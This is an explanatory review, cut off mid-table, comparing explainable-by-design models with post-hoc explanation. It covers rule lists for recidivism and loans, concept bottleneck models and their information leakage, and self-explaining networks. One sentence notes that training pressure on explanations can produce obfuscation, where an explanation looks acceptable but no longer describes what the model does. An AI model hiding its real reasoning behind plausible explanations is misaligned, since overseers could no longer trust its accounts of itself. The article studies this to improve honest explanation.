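# Training AI models to be explainable or explaining them afterward: what each costs in capability and honesty

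## Two ways to get an explanation, and how their costs are measured

A machine-learning model turns inputs into outputs using a procedure that an algorithm fitted to data, not one that a programmer wrote. A person can read the procedure if the model is small, but not if it is a large neural network, which may apply billions of fitted numbers to a single input. Researchers in explainable AI, also called interpretability, look for ways to state why such a model gave the output it did.

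One way to get an explanation from an AI model is to make the model explainable by design, which means building or training it so that a readable part of it, or a text it writes, should contain the reasons for its output. The other is to train the model for performance alone and then produce a post-hoc explanation of the finished model, using tools that played no part in its training. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, make this distinction for the language models behind chatbots and note that earlier surveys mostly covered post-hoc explanation.

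A model that has to be readable may perform worse, or need more computing power, than a similar model without that requirement. This is the capability cost. An explanation may also fail to report what the model really did, whether the model was trained to be explainable or explained afterward. A method's honesty cost is the loss of truthful reporting that it causes or hides.

### One loan refusal, explained twice

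Suppose a bank refuses a loan and owes the applicant a reason. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, sketches a rule set that could make the decision. It refuses anyone with a short credit history and a bad past account, anyone with four or more bad past accounts, and anyone with a recent missed payment and a high share of delinquent accounts. If an applicant meets the last condition, the bank can give her that condition as the reason, because it was enough for a refusal regardless of what else is in her file. The bank would need to show her only one condition even if the rule set had hundreds.

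Now suppose the bank uses a neural network. A post-hoc tool such as LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The largest terms in the formula become the reasons, such as high debt and low savings. Another kind of tool searches for a small change that would have reversed the decision, and reports, for example, that she would have qualified with $5,000 less debt and 50% more in savings. Rudin objects to this second kind because several such changes usually exist. A job paying $500 more a week might also have reversed the decision, and the bank does not know which change would be easier for her. Both kinds of tool describe how the network's output changes when the application changes, without looking inside the network.

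### Faithful, plausible and legible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of explanations that researchers had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The paper also mentions readability. For written reasoning, the useful version of readability is legibility, which means that a person or a weaker model can follow and check the reasoning.

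An explanation can have any one of these without the other two. Suppose the bank's network has learned to refuse everyone from one postcode, and the applicant lives there.

| Explanation she receives | Faithful | Plausible | Legible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A printout of every calculation the network performed | yes | no | no |
| "Your overall financial profile falls short of our standards" | no | yes | no |
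| "Your surname has nine letters, and we refuse odd-numbered surnames" | no | no | yes |

The printout is exact but useless to her. The second explanation sounds like something a bank would say, but it gives no step she could check. She can check the third by counting letters, though she would be right not to believe it.

The second row is the dangerous one. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's reasoning. They also warn that a useful explanation isn't necessarily faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the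 model works. Asking people to rate explanations measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because people who need an explanation can't see how the model reached its output.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions such as bail, parole or medical treatment, organisations should use models that people can read instead of explaining opaque ones. One of her reasons is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the opaque version unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are.

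An explanation can match a model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the datasets Rudin worked with. An explanation based on race could therefore reproduce most of the predictions of a model that doesn't use race as an input. A defendant given that explanation would read, falsely, that the model predicted his arrest because he is black.

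The proof holds strictly only for explanations that try to reproduce the whole model. A narrower explanation, such as "this model never uses the postcode", can be exactly true without reproducing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that explanations are approximations that lose information, but they conclude that researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs. They apply the same standard to readable models. Researchers treated attention, the weights that set how much a language model draws on each word of its input, as a built-in explanation until tests cast doubt on it.

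The rest of Rudin's argument is empirical: a readable model often performs just as well. Her main example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending and that takes more than 130 factors. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team that included Rudin, wrote an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. One of its lists predicts arrest within two years as follows, taking the first line that applies:

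1. Male and aged 18 to 20: arrest.
2. Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: arrest.
3. More than three prior offences: arrest.
4. Everyone else: no arrest.

The team used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. Ten times, they fitted lists on nine tenths of the records and tested them on the remaining tenth. The lists had a mean accuracy of 0.665 (standard deviation 0.018), and COMPAS had 0.660 (0.019). Neither figure is high, since about 46% of these people faced a new charge within two years, and predicting "no arrest" for everybody would score about 0.54.

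COMPAS is a poor test of this argument because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The tie shows that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate. A better test of whether complexity improves accuracy comes from Angelino and colleagues, who compared their method with random forests, support vector machines and other standard algorithms on the same data and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy.

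Rudin's explanation for such ties is the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one. The name goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called the existence of many different, equally good descriptions of the same data the "Rashomon effect". In symbols, for a family of models F, an error measure L, a best model f* and a small tolerance θ:

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

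If this set is large, a simpler function probably approximates some of its complicated models closely enough to belong to the set too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives assumptions under which such a model must exist. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models fit the randomness and do worse on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler families of models. A larger fraction of a simpler family comes close to the best. By a rule of thumb in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), similar scores from several very different algorithms suggest a large set, and the Broward County data fit that pattern. Finding a good simple model is computationally hard in general, even when one is known to exist, though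 the rule-list algorithm needed less than a minute on the Broward County data.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

This evidence comes mostly from tabular data, meaning rows of cases with columns of meaningful fields, so it may not extend to other kinds of data. Rudin largely agrees. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) ties the argument to noisy problems and grants that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer is not random, since a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin argued in 2018 that developers can still build some readability into image classifiers without losing accuracy, but that has to be shown case by case because the noise argument gives no reason to expect it.

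The trade-off is still disputed, even for tabular data, and *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) calls it "contentious". One of Rudin's better examples comes from credit scoring. The organisers of a 2018 competition by the company FICO told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterward. Rudin and colleagues instead entered a readable additive model, which lost nothing in performance and won a prize.

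Selbæk and Hammer (2026), by contrast, found an advantage for opaque models in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. Across 13 real datasets, four kinds of opaque model averaged an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a readable additive model that sums one curve per field. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) They attribute the gap to interactions between fields, which a sum of separate curves cannot express. A readable model that allowed pairs of fields to interact might have narrowed the gap.

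The reported gaps for newer designs are about the same size. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) fits a separate linear formula for each case. Over 386 evaluations, this method trailed TabICLv2, a large pretrained network for tables, by 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost, a widely used tree-based method, in 266 of them. The readable neural network in *XNNTab* (2025) matched opaque models on most datasets and fell slightly behind tree-based ones on another.

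A difference of about one point on a benchmark is real, but Rudin argues that benchmarks are the wrong way to compare models. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly, which a comparison on a fixed dataset can't measure.

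### Measuring the capability cost

Every such figure depends on the baseline. A fair baseline is a model that has the same size, training data and amount of computation but wasn't trained to be explainable. Rudin objects to comparing a 1984 decision-tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network and attributing the difference in performance to readability. The opposite error, understating the cost of explainability, is also common because researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with.

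Comparisons should also count computation, even when accuracy does not suffer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found that those which explicitly search for small models take significantly longer to train, which it calls an "interpretability tax". The method of Eisenberg and colleagues instead needs extra computation for each case, because it runs TabICLv2 to find similar past cases before fitting its linear formula. The 1.1-point loss therefore comes from adding a readable last step to an opaque network. The formula's coefficients do not show how the fields influenced the choice of past cases.

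### Measuring the honesty cost

To test faithfulness, researchers change the supposed reason and see whether the output changes. If the bank with the postcode problem blames a refusal on low income, a tester can raise the income on the application and run the network again. The network still refuses the application but approves it when the tester changes the postcode, so the explanation fails the test. Researchers can do the same with a concept in a model that has a layer of human-named concepts, or with a step in the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

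For text classifiers, Jacovi and Goldberg describe the test as erasure, in which testers delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the decision changes. In a companion test, they keep only those words and see whether the decision stays the same. Testers need both because erasure alone can count a true reason as false. For example, suppose an applicant under the readable rule set has five bad past accounts and also meets the missed-payment condition. The bank truthfully cites the missed payment, but erasing it would still leave her with a refusal because of the bad accounts.

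Altered inputs can also be unrealistic. An application with ten times the income but the same job and savings may resemble none in the data, so a model's behaviour on it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because every test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the results vary across tasks and models.

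Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures of quality gave the intact versions better scores. Faithfulness correlation, which replaces groups of fields with average values and compares the change in output with the change the explanation predicts, did so 98% of the time. Infidelity, another established measure, gave the intact explanation a better score than a shuffled one in only 35% of cases. Two measures that favour explanations concentrated on few fields did worse than chance at every level of damage. A good score for honesty therefore means little unless the measure has been shown to give bad explanations worse scores.

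### Training by loss and by reward

A neural network starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The developer chooses a loss, a formula that gives a single number for how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples. An algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats this with new examples many thousands of times. In training by reward, the model produces an output, and a person, a program or another model scores it. The algorithm then shifts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In both kinds of training, the developer's intentions affect the weights only through the loss or the score.

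Anything that enters the loss or reward therefore becomes a target. The recidivism rules came from a search and not from a neural network, but they show the effect in miniature. The search minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of a rule. Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005, so an extra rule has to remove at least half a percentage point of error, which is about 31 people in a training set of 6,217. The lists come out short because the formula charges for length.

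Faithfulness is hard to put into a formula, unlike length, which can be measured by counting rules, so a developer who wants to train for good explanations has to use a proxy. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. It learns to produce what a person would have written, so its explanations are plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model. Stronger training pressure can lead to obfuscation, where the explanation looks acceptable but no longer describes what the model does. A post-hoc tool creates no such pressure as long as its output is kept out of the loss, and its errors are approximation errors.

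## A concept bottleneck for bird species and knee X-rays

Rule lists work on loan files because every field already means something. Even a short rule about pixels would not help a reader, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. A concept bottleneck model therefore uses two networks. The first scores the image on a list of named concepts, such as "black wings" or "bone spur". The second, which is much smaller, predicts the answer from those scores alone, so the scores serve as the explanation.

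Researchers had built such models by 2009, but networks trained straight from image to answer soon overtook them. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea with modern networks and measured its effect on accuracy. They take an ordinary image network, resize one layer to have one neuron per concept, and add a loss that trains each neuron to predict its concept. Training requires images in which people have labelled the concepts, but the finished model needs only the image.

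The team tried the concept bottleneck on two tasks. In one, the model grades the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts that radiologists also grade, such as narrowing of the joint space. In the other, it identifies the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird (the CUB dataset), using 112 yes/no concepts for features like wing colour and beak shape. The bird labels were noisy, so the team gave every bird the majority label of its species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having black wings, even one whose wings are out of view.

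### Three ways to train the model

One network, g, maps an image x to concepts, and a second, f, maps those concepts to an answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training, when f starts to receive g's predictions. In sequential training, g learns in the same way, but f then learns from g's predictions and can adapt to its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

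Σᵢ [ L_Y( f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) + λ Σⱼ L_C( gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ ) ]

where yᵢ is the right answer for image i, cᵢⱼ is the true value of its concept j, and L_Y and L_C measure the errors in the answer and in each concept. The number λ sets the price of a wrong concept. At λ = 0 the formula describes an ordinary network with no interest in concepts, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. The team chose the λ that gave the best answers while keeping the concepts accurate, which was 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

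| Model | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | X-ray concept error | Bird concept error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Standard network with an added concept loss | 0.425 | 16.2% | | |

The X-ray figures are root-mean-square errors on a severity scale from 0 to 3. On X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error and may have reduced it slightly. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the X-rays matched the standard network trained on all of them. On birds, the joint model's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the standard network's, and the other two bottleneck models' rates were more than 6 points higher.

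The network in the last row of the table is arguably the fairer baseline. It was trained with the same concept labels, but its answer did not have to pass through the concepts. It beat the joint bottleneck by 3.7 points on birds and lost to it very slightly on X-rays. Learning concepts such as wing colour therefore helps a network identify birds, and the joint bottleneck is less accurate on birds because its answer can use only those concepts.

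The joint bottleneck was more accurate than the standard network when the backgrounds of the bird photographs changed. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in a different kind during testing. The standard network got 62.7% of these test images wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48.2% wrong. Many species share a concept such as "black wings", so the concept appears against many backgrounds during training and the network is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

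The figures marked "probe" compare the bottleneck with post-hoc explanation. A probe is a simple linear predictor that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained network. Here they used probes to test whether the standard network had formed the same concepts on its own. On birds, the probes made nearly three times as many concept errors as the bottlenecks. Even an accurate probe would not show whether the network uses a concept, because researchers can't use the probe to change that concept alone and see how the answer changes.

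### Correcting a concept at test time

In a bottleneck model, someone can make that change, which is called a test-time intervention. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can overwrite its score, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by copying true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

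Independent models did slightly worse than the others without corrections, but they did best once the simulated expert had corrected every concept, because their f had been trained on true concept values. On birds, the expert corrected concepts in groups, such as everything about wing colour, and correcting several groups improved accuracy substantially. Koh and colleagues note that these results are optimistic, since real experts make mistakes and birds of one species do not all look alike.

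Unlike the others, one X-ray model had a slightly higher error when it was given the true concepts. The team had trained it jointly with λ = 0.01 instead of 1, so concept errors added very little to its training loss. Its f evidently relied on something in the concept scores other than the concepts.

### How a concept score carries more than its name

Researchers call this leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information that isn't part of what the concepts mean. To see how it arises, suppose two bird species share every concept on the list, including black wings, and photographs of the two are equally common. If f receives only yes or no for each concept, it receives identical inputs for both species and can't tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy.

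Now suppose f receives the scores themselves, and g gives "black wings" a score of 0.80 for every bird of species A and 0.95 for every bird of species B. Both scores round to "yes", so the concept is 100% accurate. But f can still separate the species perfectly by labeling every bird that scores below 0.9 as A and every bird that scores above it as B. A reader sees "black wings: yes" for both species and takes the number as a degree of confidence. The scores might actually differ because of the shape of the tail, which appears nowhere in the explanation.

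Joint training rewards this. The usual loss for a yes/no concept is −ln(p) when the truth is "yes" and the score is p, so scores of 0.80 and 0.95 give losses of 0.22 and 0.05, or 0.14 on average. Guessing between two species gives a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and telling them apart reduces that to almost zero. Training can therefore lower the species loss by about 0.69 while adding λ × 0.14 for the concept. That addition is negligible when λ is 0.01 and still much smaller than the reduction when λ is 1. A much higher λ would push the two scores closer together, say to 0.990 and 0.999, but f could learn to magnify the remaining difference.

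The example also shows how an accurate correction can make predictions worse. Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that the wings are black and sets the score to 1. Both species now score above the cutoff, so f labels every bird as species B, and accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

### The experiments that found leakage

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) demonstrated the effect with handwritten digits. The task was to say whether a digit is odd or even, the concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the dataset contained no 4s or 5s. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which couldn't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. The soft scores (the numbers before rounding) still predicted the answer better than hard yes/no values did, presumably because they varied with the shape of each digit.

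*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used synthetic data on which an honest model should have an accuracy of about 0.5. A model with soft concepts scored far higher, and hard concepts brought it back to about 0.5. But rounding also discards legitimate information. A blurry photograph should lower a model's confidence about the wings, and f can use that uncertainty. The paper's remedy was to run the concept network several times with random parts switched off, round each result to yes or no, and average the answers. This kept accuracy near 0.5 on that data and raised it on datasets where uncertainty about the concepts was informative.

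*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) returned to the knee X-rays and the birds and found a different problem. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, showed that under all three kinds of training, concept scores often did not depend on meaningful parts of the image. So a model can be right about the wings without relying on the pixels that show them. The bottleneck makes only the second half of the computation readable, because the network from image to concepts is as opaque as any other.

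### Two measures of leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, as the example of the two species shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed measuring leakage with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and the mutual information I(a; b) is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

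Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much a learned concept ĉᵢ reveals about the answer with how much the true concept cᵢ reveals:

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

For the two species, H(y) is one bit. The true value of "black wings" is always "yes", so it gives no information about the species, but the learned score gives the full bit. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum.

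The interconcept leakage score makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) )

It rises above zero if, for example, the score for wing colour contains more information about the beak than the usual correlation between wings and beaks explains. Averaging each score over all concepts, or all pairs of concepts, gives a figure for the whole model.

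To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the harm that leakage does under intervention. They gave a model's f the true value of every concept and measured how far its accuracy fell short of a fresh predictor trained on true concepts. Across soft models trained on CUB, this shortfall had a correlation of 0.72 with CTL and 0.67 with ICL. Its correlation with an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was 0.44, which was not statistically significant. CTL's correlation was significant in all eight of their dataset settings, but it ranged from 0.84 on synthetic shapes to 0.49 on photographs of skin lesions. CTL therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the shortfall between models on skin lesions, the closest of these datasets to real medical use.

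The synthetic shapes gave the clearest case of hidden damage. Two models had perfect concept and task accuracy, but when the researchers supplied the true concepts, task accuracy fell by 67 points in one model and not at all in the other. Their training differed only in λ, which was 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other.

CTL can miss leakage because it is a subtraction. If a concept score loses some of its proper information and gains the same amount of improper information, its CTL is zero. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* by estimating a single quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information all the learned concepts together add about the answer once all the true concepts are known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and learned concepts together. So far they have validated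 the estimate mainly on synthetic data, where it usually tracked the amount of leakage they had added but was sometimes negative, which the true quantity cannot be.

### What causes leakage

Parisini and colleagues used their scores to look for causes of leakage and found, as expected, that a low λ was one. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero in soft models, and when λ exceeded about 10, the models began to learn the task badly or leak more again. Models also leaked more when the concept scores weren't limited to values between 0 and 1, since an unbounded number has more room for extra information.

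Leakage depended strongly on whether the list of concepts was complete, and it rose in 14 of 15 kinds of model when the researchers removed a large share of the concepts. On CUB, a predictor given the true value of every concept can identify every species, but with the shortened list its accuracy was 83.6%. Joint training pushes the model to recover the missing accuracy through the concept scores.

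The remaining cause of leakage is an f that is too simple, so making f easier to read can make the concept scores less trustworthy. Developers often make f a weighted sum so that people can see how much each concept counts. If the true relation between the concepts and the answer is more complicated than a sum, training makes the concept scores carry the complexity that f leaves out. A too-simple f increased leakage in 7 of 9 kinds of model, and a high λ generally did not prevent it.

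Concept embedding models leak by design. They represent each concept with two lists of numbers, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mix them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

mixed vector = p × (present vector) + (1 − p) × (absent vector)

The network computes both vectors anew for each image, and f receives the mixed vectors. The training loss compares only p with the concept label, so the vectors can carry almost anything else about the image. These models often match ordinary networks in accuracy, and Parisini and colleagues argue that this extra content is the reason. They cite a result from the original work on the design, where removing up to 90% of the concepts from CUB left accuracy essentially unchanged. The removed concepts therefore explained little about the model's predictions.

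### The accuracy gap in 2026

How much accuracy a bottleneck loses still depends heavily on the model it is compared with. Koh and colleagues (2020) found a gap of 2.4 points on birds, with 82.5% for their opaque model and 80.1% for their bottleneck. On the same dataset, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.9% for an opaque model and 70.8% for a soft joint bottleneck, a gap of 21 points. This gap is larger because the opaque model was much better than the 2020 one and the bottleneck was worse. On AwA2, a dataset of animals, the 2026 paper's gap was under 2 points.

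Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, found no loss of accuracy. Their bottleneck scored 70.1% on CUB, against 67.4% for an opaque baseline, and was more accurate on all 11 of their datasets, averaging 78.4% against the baseline's 76.3%. But the baseline was only a linear predictor on top of a frozen image network, which is much weaker than a network trained for the task. The bottleneck also learned from concept labels produced with the help of GPT-4o and a second image network, and the baseline had neither. Eight other recent bottlenecks in the same comparison scored between 58.6% and 68.0% on CUB, and only one beat the baseline.

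Some developers close the gap by letting information bypass the concepts. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes models that predict the answer from the concepts plus something extra, such as an unnamed vector computed from the image. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that part of the prediction then no longer depends on anything a person can understand. It proposes training the bottleneck to imitate an opaque "teacher" model instead. Imitation can help f make better use of the concepts it has, but it cannot supply information the concepts lack. If the list of concepts is incomplete, any gain beyond the ceiling would have to come from leakage.

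*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) tested how much of a model's accuracy its visible concept scores can account for, by fitting a linear predictor to those scores and comparing its accuracy with the model's. The shortfall was 3.61 points for an ordinary bottleneck in the easier of two settings, and larger for a concept embedding model. Given the embedding model's internal vectors instead, the same linear method came within 2 points of the model's 76.91%, so the information missing from the scores users see was in those vectors. The ordinary bottleneck's shortfall is harder to interpret because its own label predictor, f, was trained together with the rest of the network and the linear predictor was not.

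#### Penalising surplus information

Galliamov and colleagues attack leakage during training. They add a penalty on the mutual information between image and concepts, so that the objective, which training tries to make as large as possible, becomes

I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C)

Here X is the image, Z the network's internal representation of it, C the concepts and Y the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. On CUB the penalty raised the accuracy of the soft joint bottleneck from 70.8% to 72.7%, and that of a hard independent one from 64.4% to 69.1%. On a third dataset, aPY, it raised the soft joint model from 79.7% to 86.0%, within one percentage point of the opaque model. Results on AwA2 were mixed, and several models got slightly worse.

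Removing leaked information can make a model more accurate, probably because much of that information is irrelevant detail memorised from the training images, and a network that memorises less does better on new ones. Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and more reliable interventions. Still, the formula doesn't distinguish proper from improper information about the answer. A score that separates species A from species B adds to I(C; Y) whatever the concept is called. The penalty discourages such a signal but doesn't rule it out.

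#### Concepts without human labels

Marking 112 concepts on thousands of photographs is expensive, so many newer bottlenecks get their concept labels from a vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested three such designs on three datasets, using the experts' list of concepts so that only the labels differed. The vision-language models' labels could differ noticeably from the experts'. Many of the resulting bottlenecks gave correct answers from poor concepts, and task accuracy was only weakly related to concept quality.

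Their test for leakage ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, takes the weakest few, and trains one simple classifier on those true values and another on the model's predicted values for the same concepts. If the classifier trained on predicted values is more accurate, the model has put information into them beyond the concepts themselves. In one of their examples, a classifier of celebrity photographs stores the name on a basketball shirt in the concept "young" and uses it to predict "male".

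Zhao and colleagues label an image with a concept only if the concept is on the list for the image's class, so the labels already contain information about the class. The majority vote in the 2020 bird data had the same effect. A network trained to match such labels learns to include information about the species in its prediction of, for example, wing colour, and a measure that treats these labels as correct will not count this as leakage.

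### Is some leakage benign?

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), whose earlier work introduced concept embedding models, proposes controlling leakage and argues that trying to eliminate it is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. A model that can use only its concepts will then be inaccurate, and few people will use it.

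On this account, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions. First, the leaked part R must contain what the image reveals about the answer beyond the concepts, that is, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Second, what a concept itself contributes to the answer must be in a separate part of the representation, the part that an intervention changes. In the example of the two birds, "black wings" would be 1 for both species, and an extra, unnamed neuron would carry the difference between them. A birdwatcher could then confirm the black wings without erasing that difference.

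To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the answer after someone has set every concept to its true value. This trains the model to give good answers when people correct it. Adding the term to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10%.

The main experiment kept only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. An independent bottleneck, with almost no leakage, identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with the same 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed neurons reached 73.3% when trained with the new term, and it improved further as the simulated expert corrected its concepts. Its concepts were about as accurate as the independent model's. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the model trained with the new term shared 4.3 of the five with the independent model, while a leaky model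 trained without the term shared 2.0. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5.

These results show that leakage does not always ruin interventions. Parisini and colleagues had already observed that embedding models can leak heavily and still respond well to corrections, and concluded that intervening on such models is a poor test of leakage. Both sides can therefore accept the experiment and still disagree about whether the explanation is honest.

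Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence on that question is weaker. The leaky model was right about 26 percentage points more often than the independent one, although both had the same 22 concepts and recognised them about equally well. The extra correct answers must come mostly from the 500 unnamed neurons. Comparing the five largest weights cannot rule this out, because hundreds of small weights can together have more effect than five large ones. For at least a quarter of the photographs, the leaky model was right and the independent one was wrong, and a reader who sees only the 22 concepts cannot tell why.

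Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions, so both kinds of model offer partial explanations and one might as well use the more accurate. This reply conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. The independent model's concepts do not fully explain the bird's species, but they do account for the model's answer, even when it is wrong, because f had almost no other input. The leaky model's concepts do not fully explain the species or account for the answer.

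Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a tissue sample, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts, so the model learns to encode hints of spread in the tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade. Benign leakage would solve that problem by moving the hints into an unnamed neuron. But the recommendation would still appear to follow from the tumour grade when it in fact follows from signs of spread that the doctor hasn't seen. Telling her how much of each recommendation came from unnamed neurons would help, but she still wouldn't know what those neurons had detected.

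Unnamed neurons also create a risk of shortcuts, because they can carry the background of a photograph as easily as the shape of a tail. The bottleneck's better results on birds with changed backgrounds depended on keeping background information out. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can badly damage interventions when new data differ from the training data, and does not try to rebut the concern about shortcuts, regarding it as a problem of neural networks in general. In the experiment with the most classes, 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each, the leaky models needed 75% of their unnamed neurons switched off at random during training to keep them from memorising the images.

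Parisini and colleagues recommend training several predictors, from simple to complex, on the true concepts alone before building a bottleneck. If none is accurate enough and nobody can supply more concepts, they conclude that the data do not suit a concept-based model. For the birds with 22 concepts, following that advice would mean abandoning the bottleneck or accepting about 48% accuracy.

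## Self-explaining networks and prototype classifiers

A concept bottleneck needs people to choose a list of concepts and label images with them. Two other designs learn their concepts from the data and keep only the last step of the calculation readable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, proposed a model that multiplies each concept's value by a weight and adds up the results:

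f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) is how strongly concept i is present in the input x, and θᵢ(x) is the concept's weight, or how much it counts towards the answer. In an ordinary linear formula, such as a simple credit score, the weights are the same for every input. In a self-explaining network, a second neural network computes new weights for each input, so the model can handle problems too complicated for fixed weights.

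The model learns its concepts without human labels. Part of the training loss requires it to rebuild the input from its concept values, and another part keeps most of those values near zero. To interpret a concept, a person looks at the training examples that score highest on it. In a model trained on handwritten digits, the top examples for one concept had diagonal strokes and were mostly 7s.

### A prediction worked by hand

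Suppose a model of this kind has three concepts and is classifying a handwritten 7. It computes a score for each digit, two of which are shown here with invented numbers.

| Concept | Value h | Weight for "7" | Contribution | Weight for "9" | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagonal stroke | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Closed loop | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.30 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| Bar at the top | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.20 | −0.5 | −0.40 |
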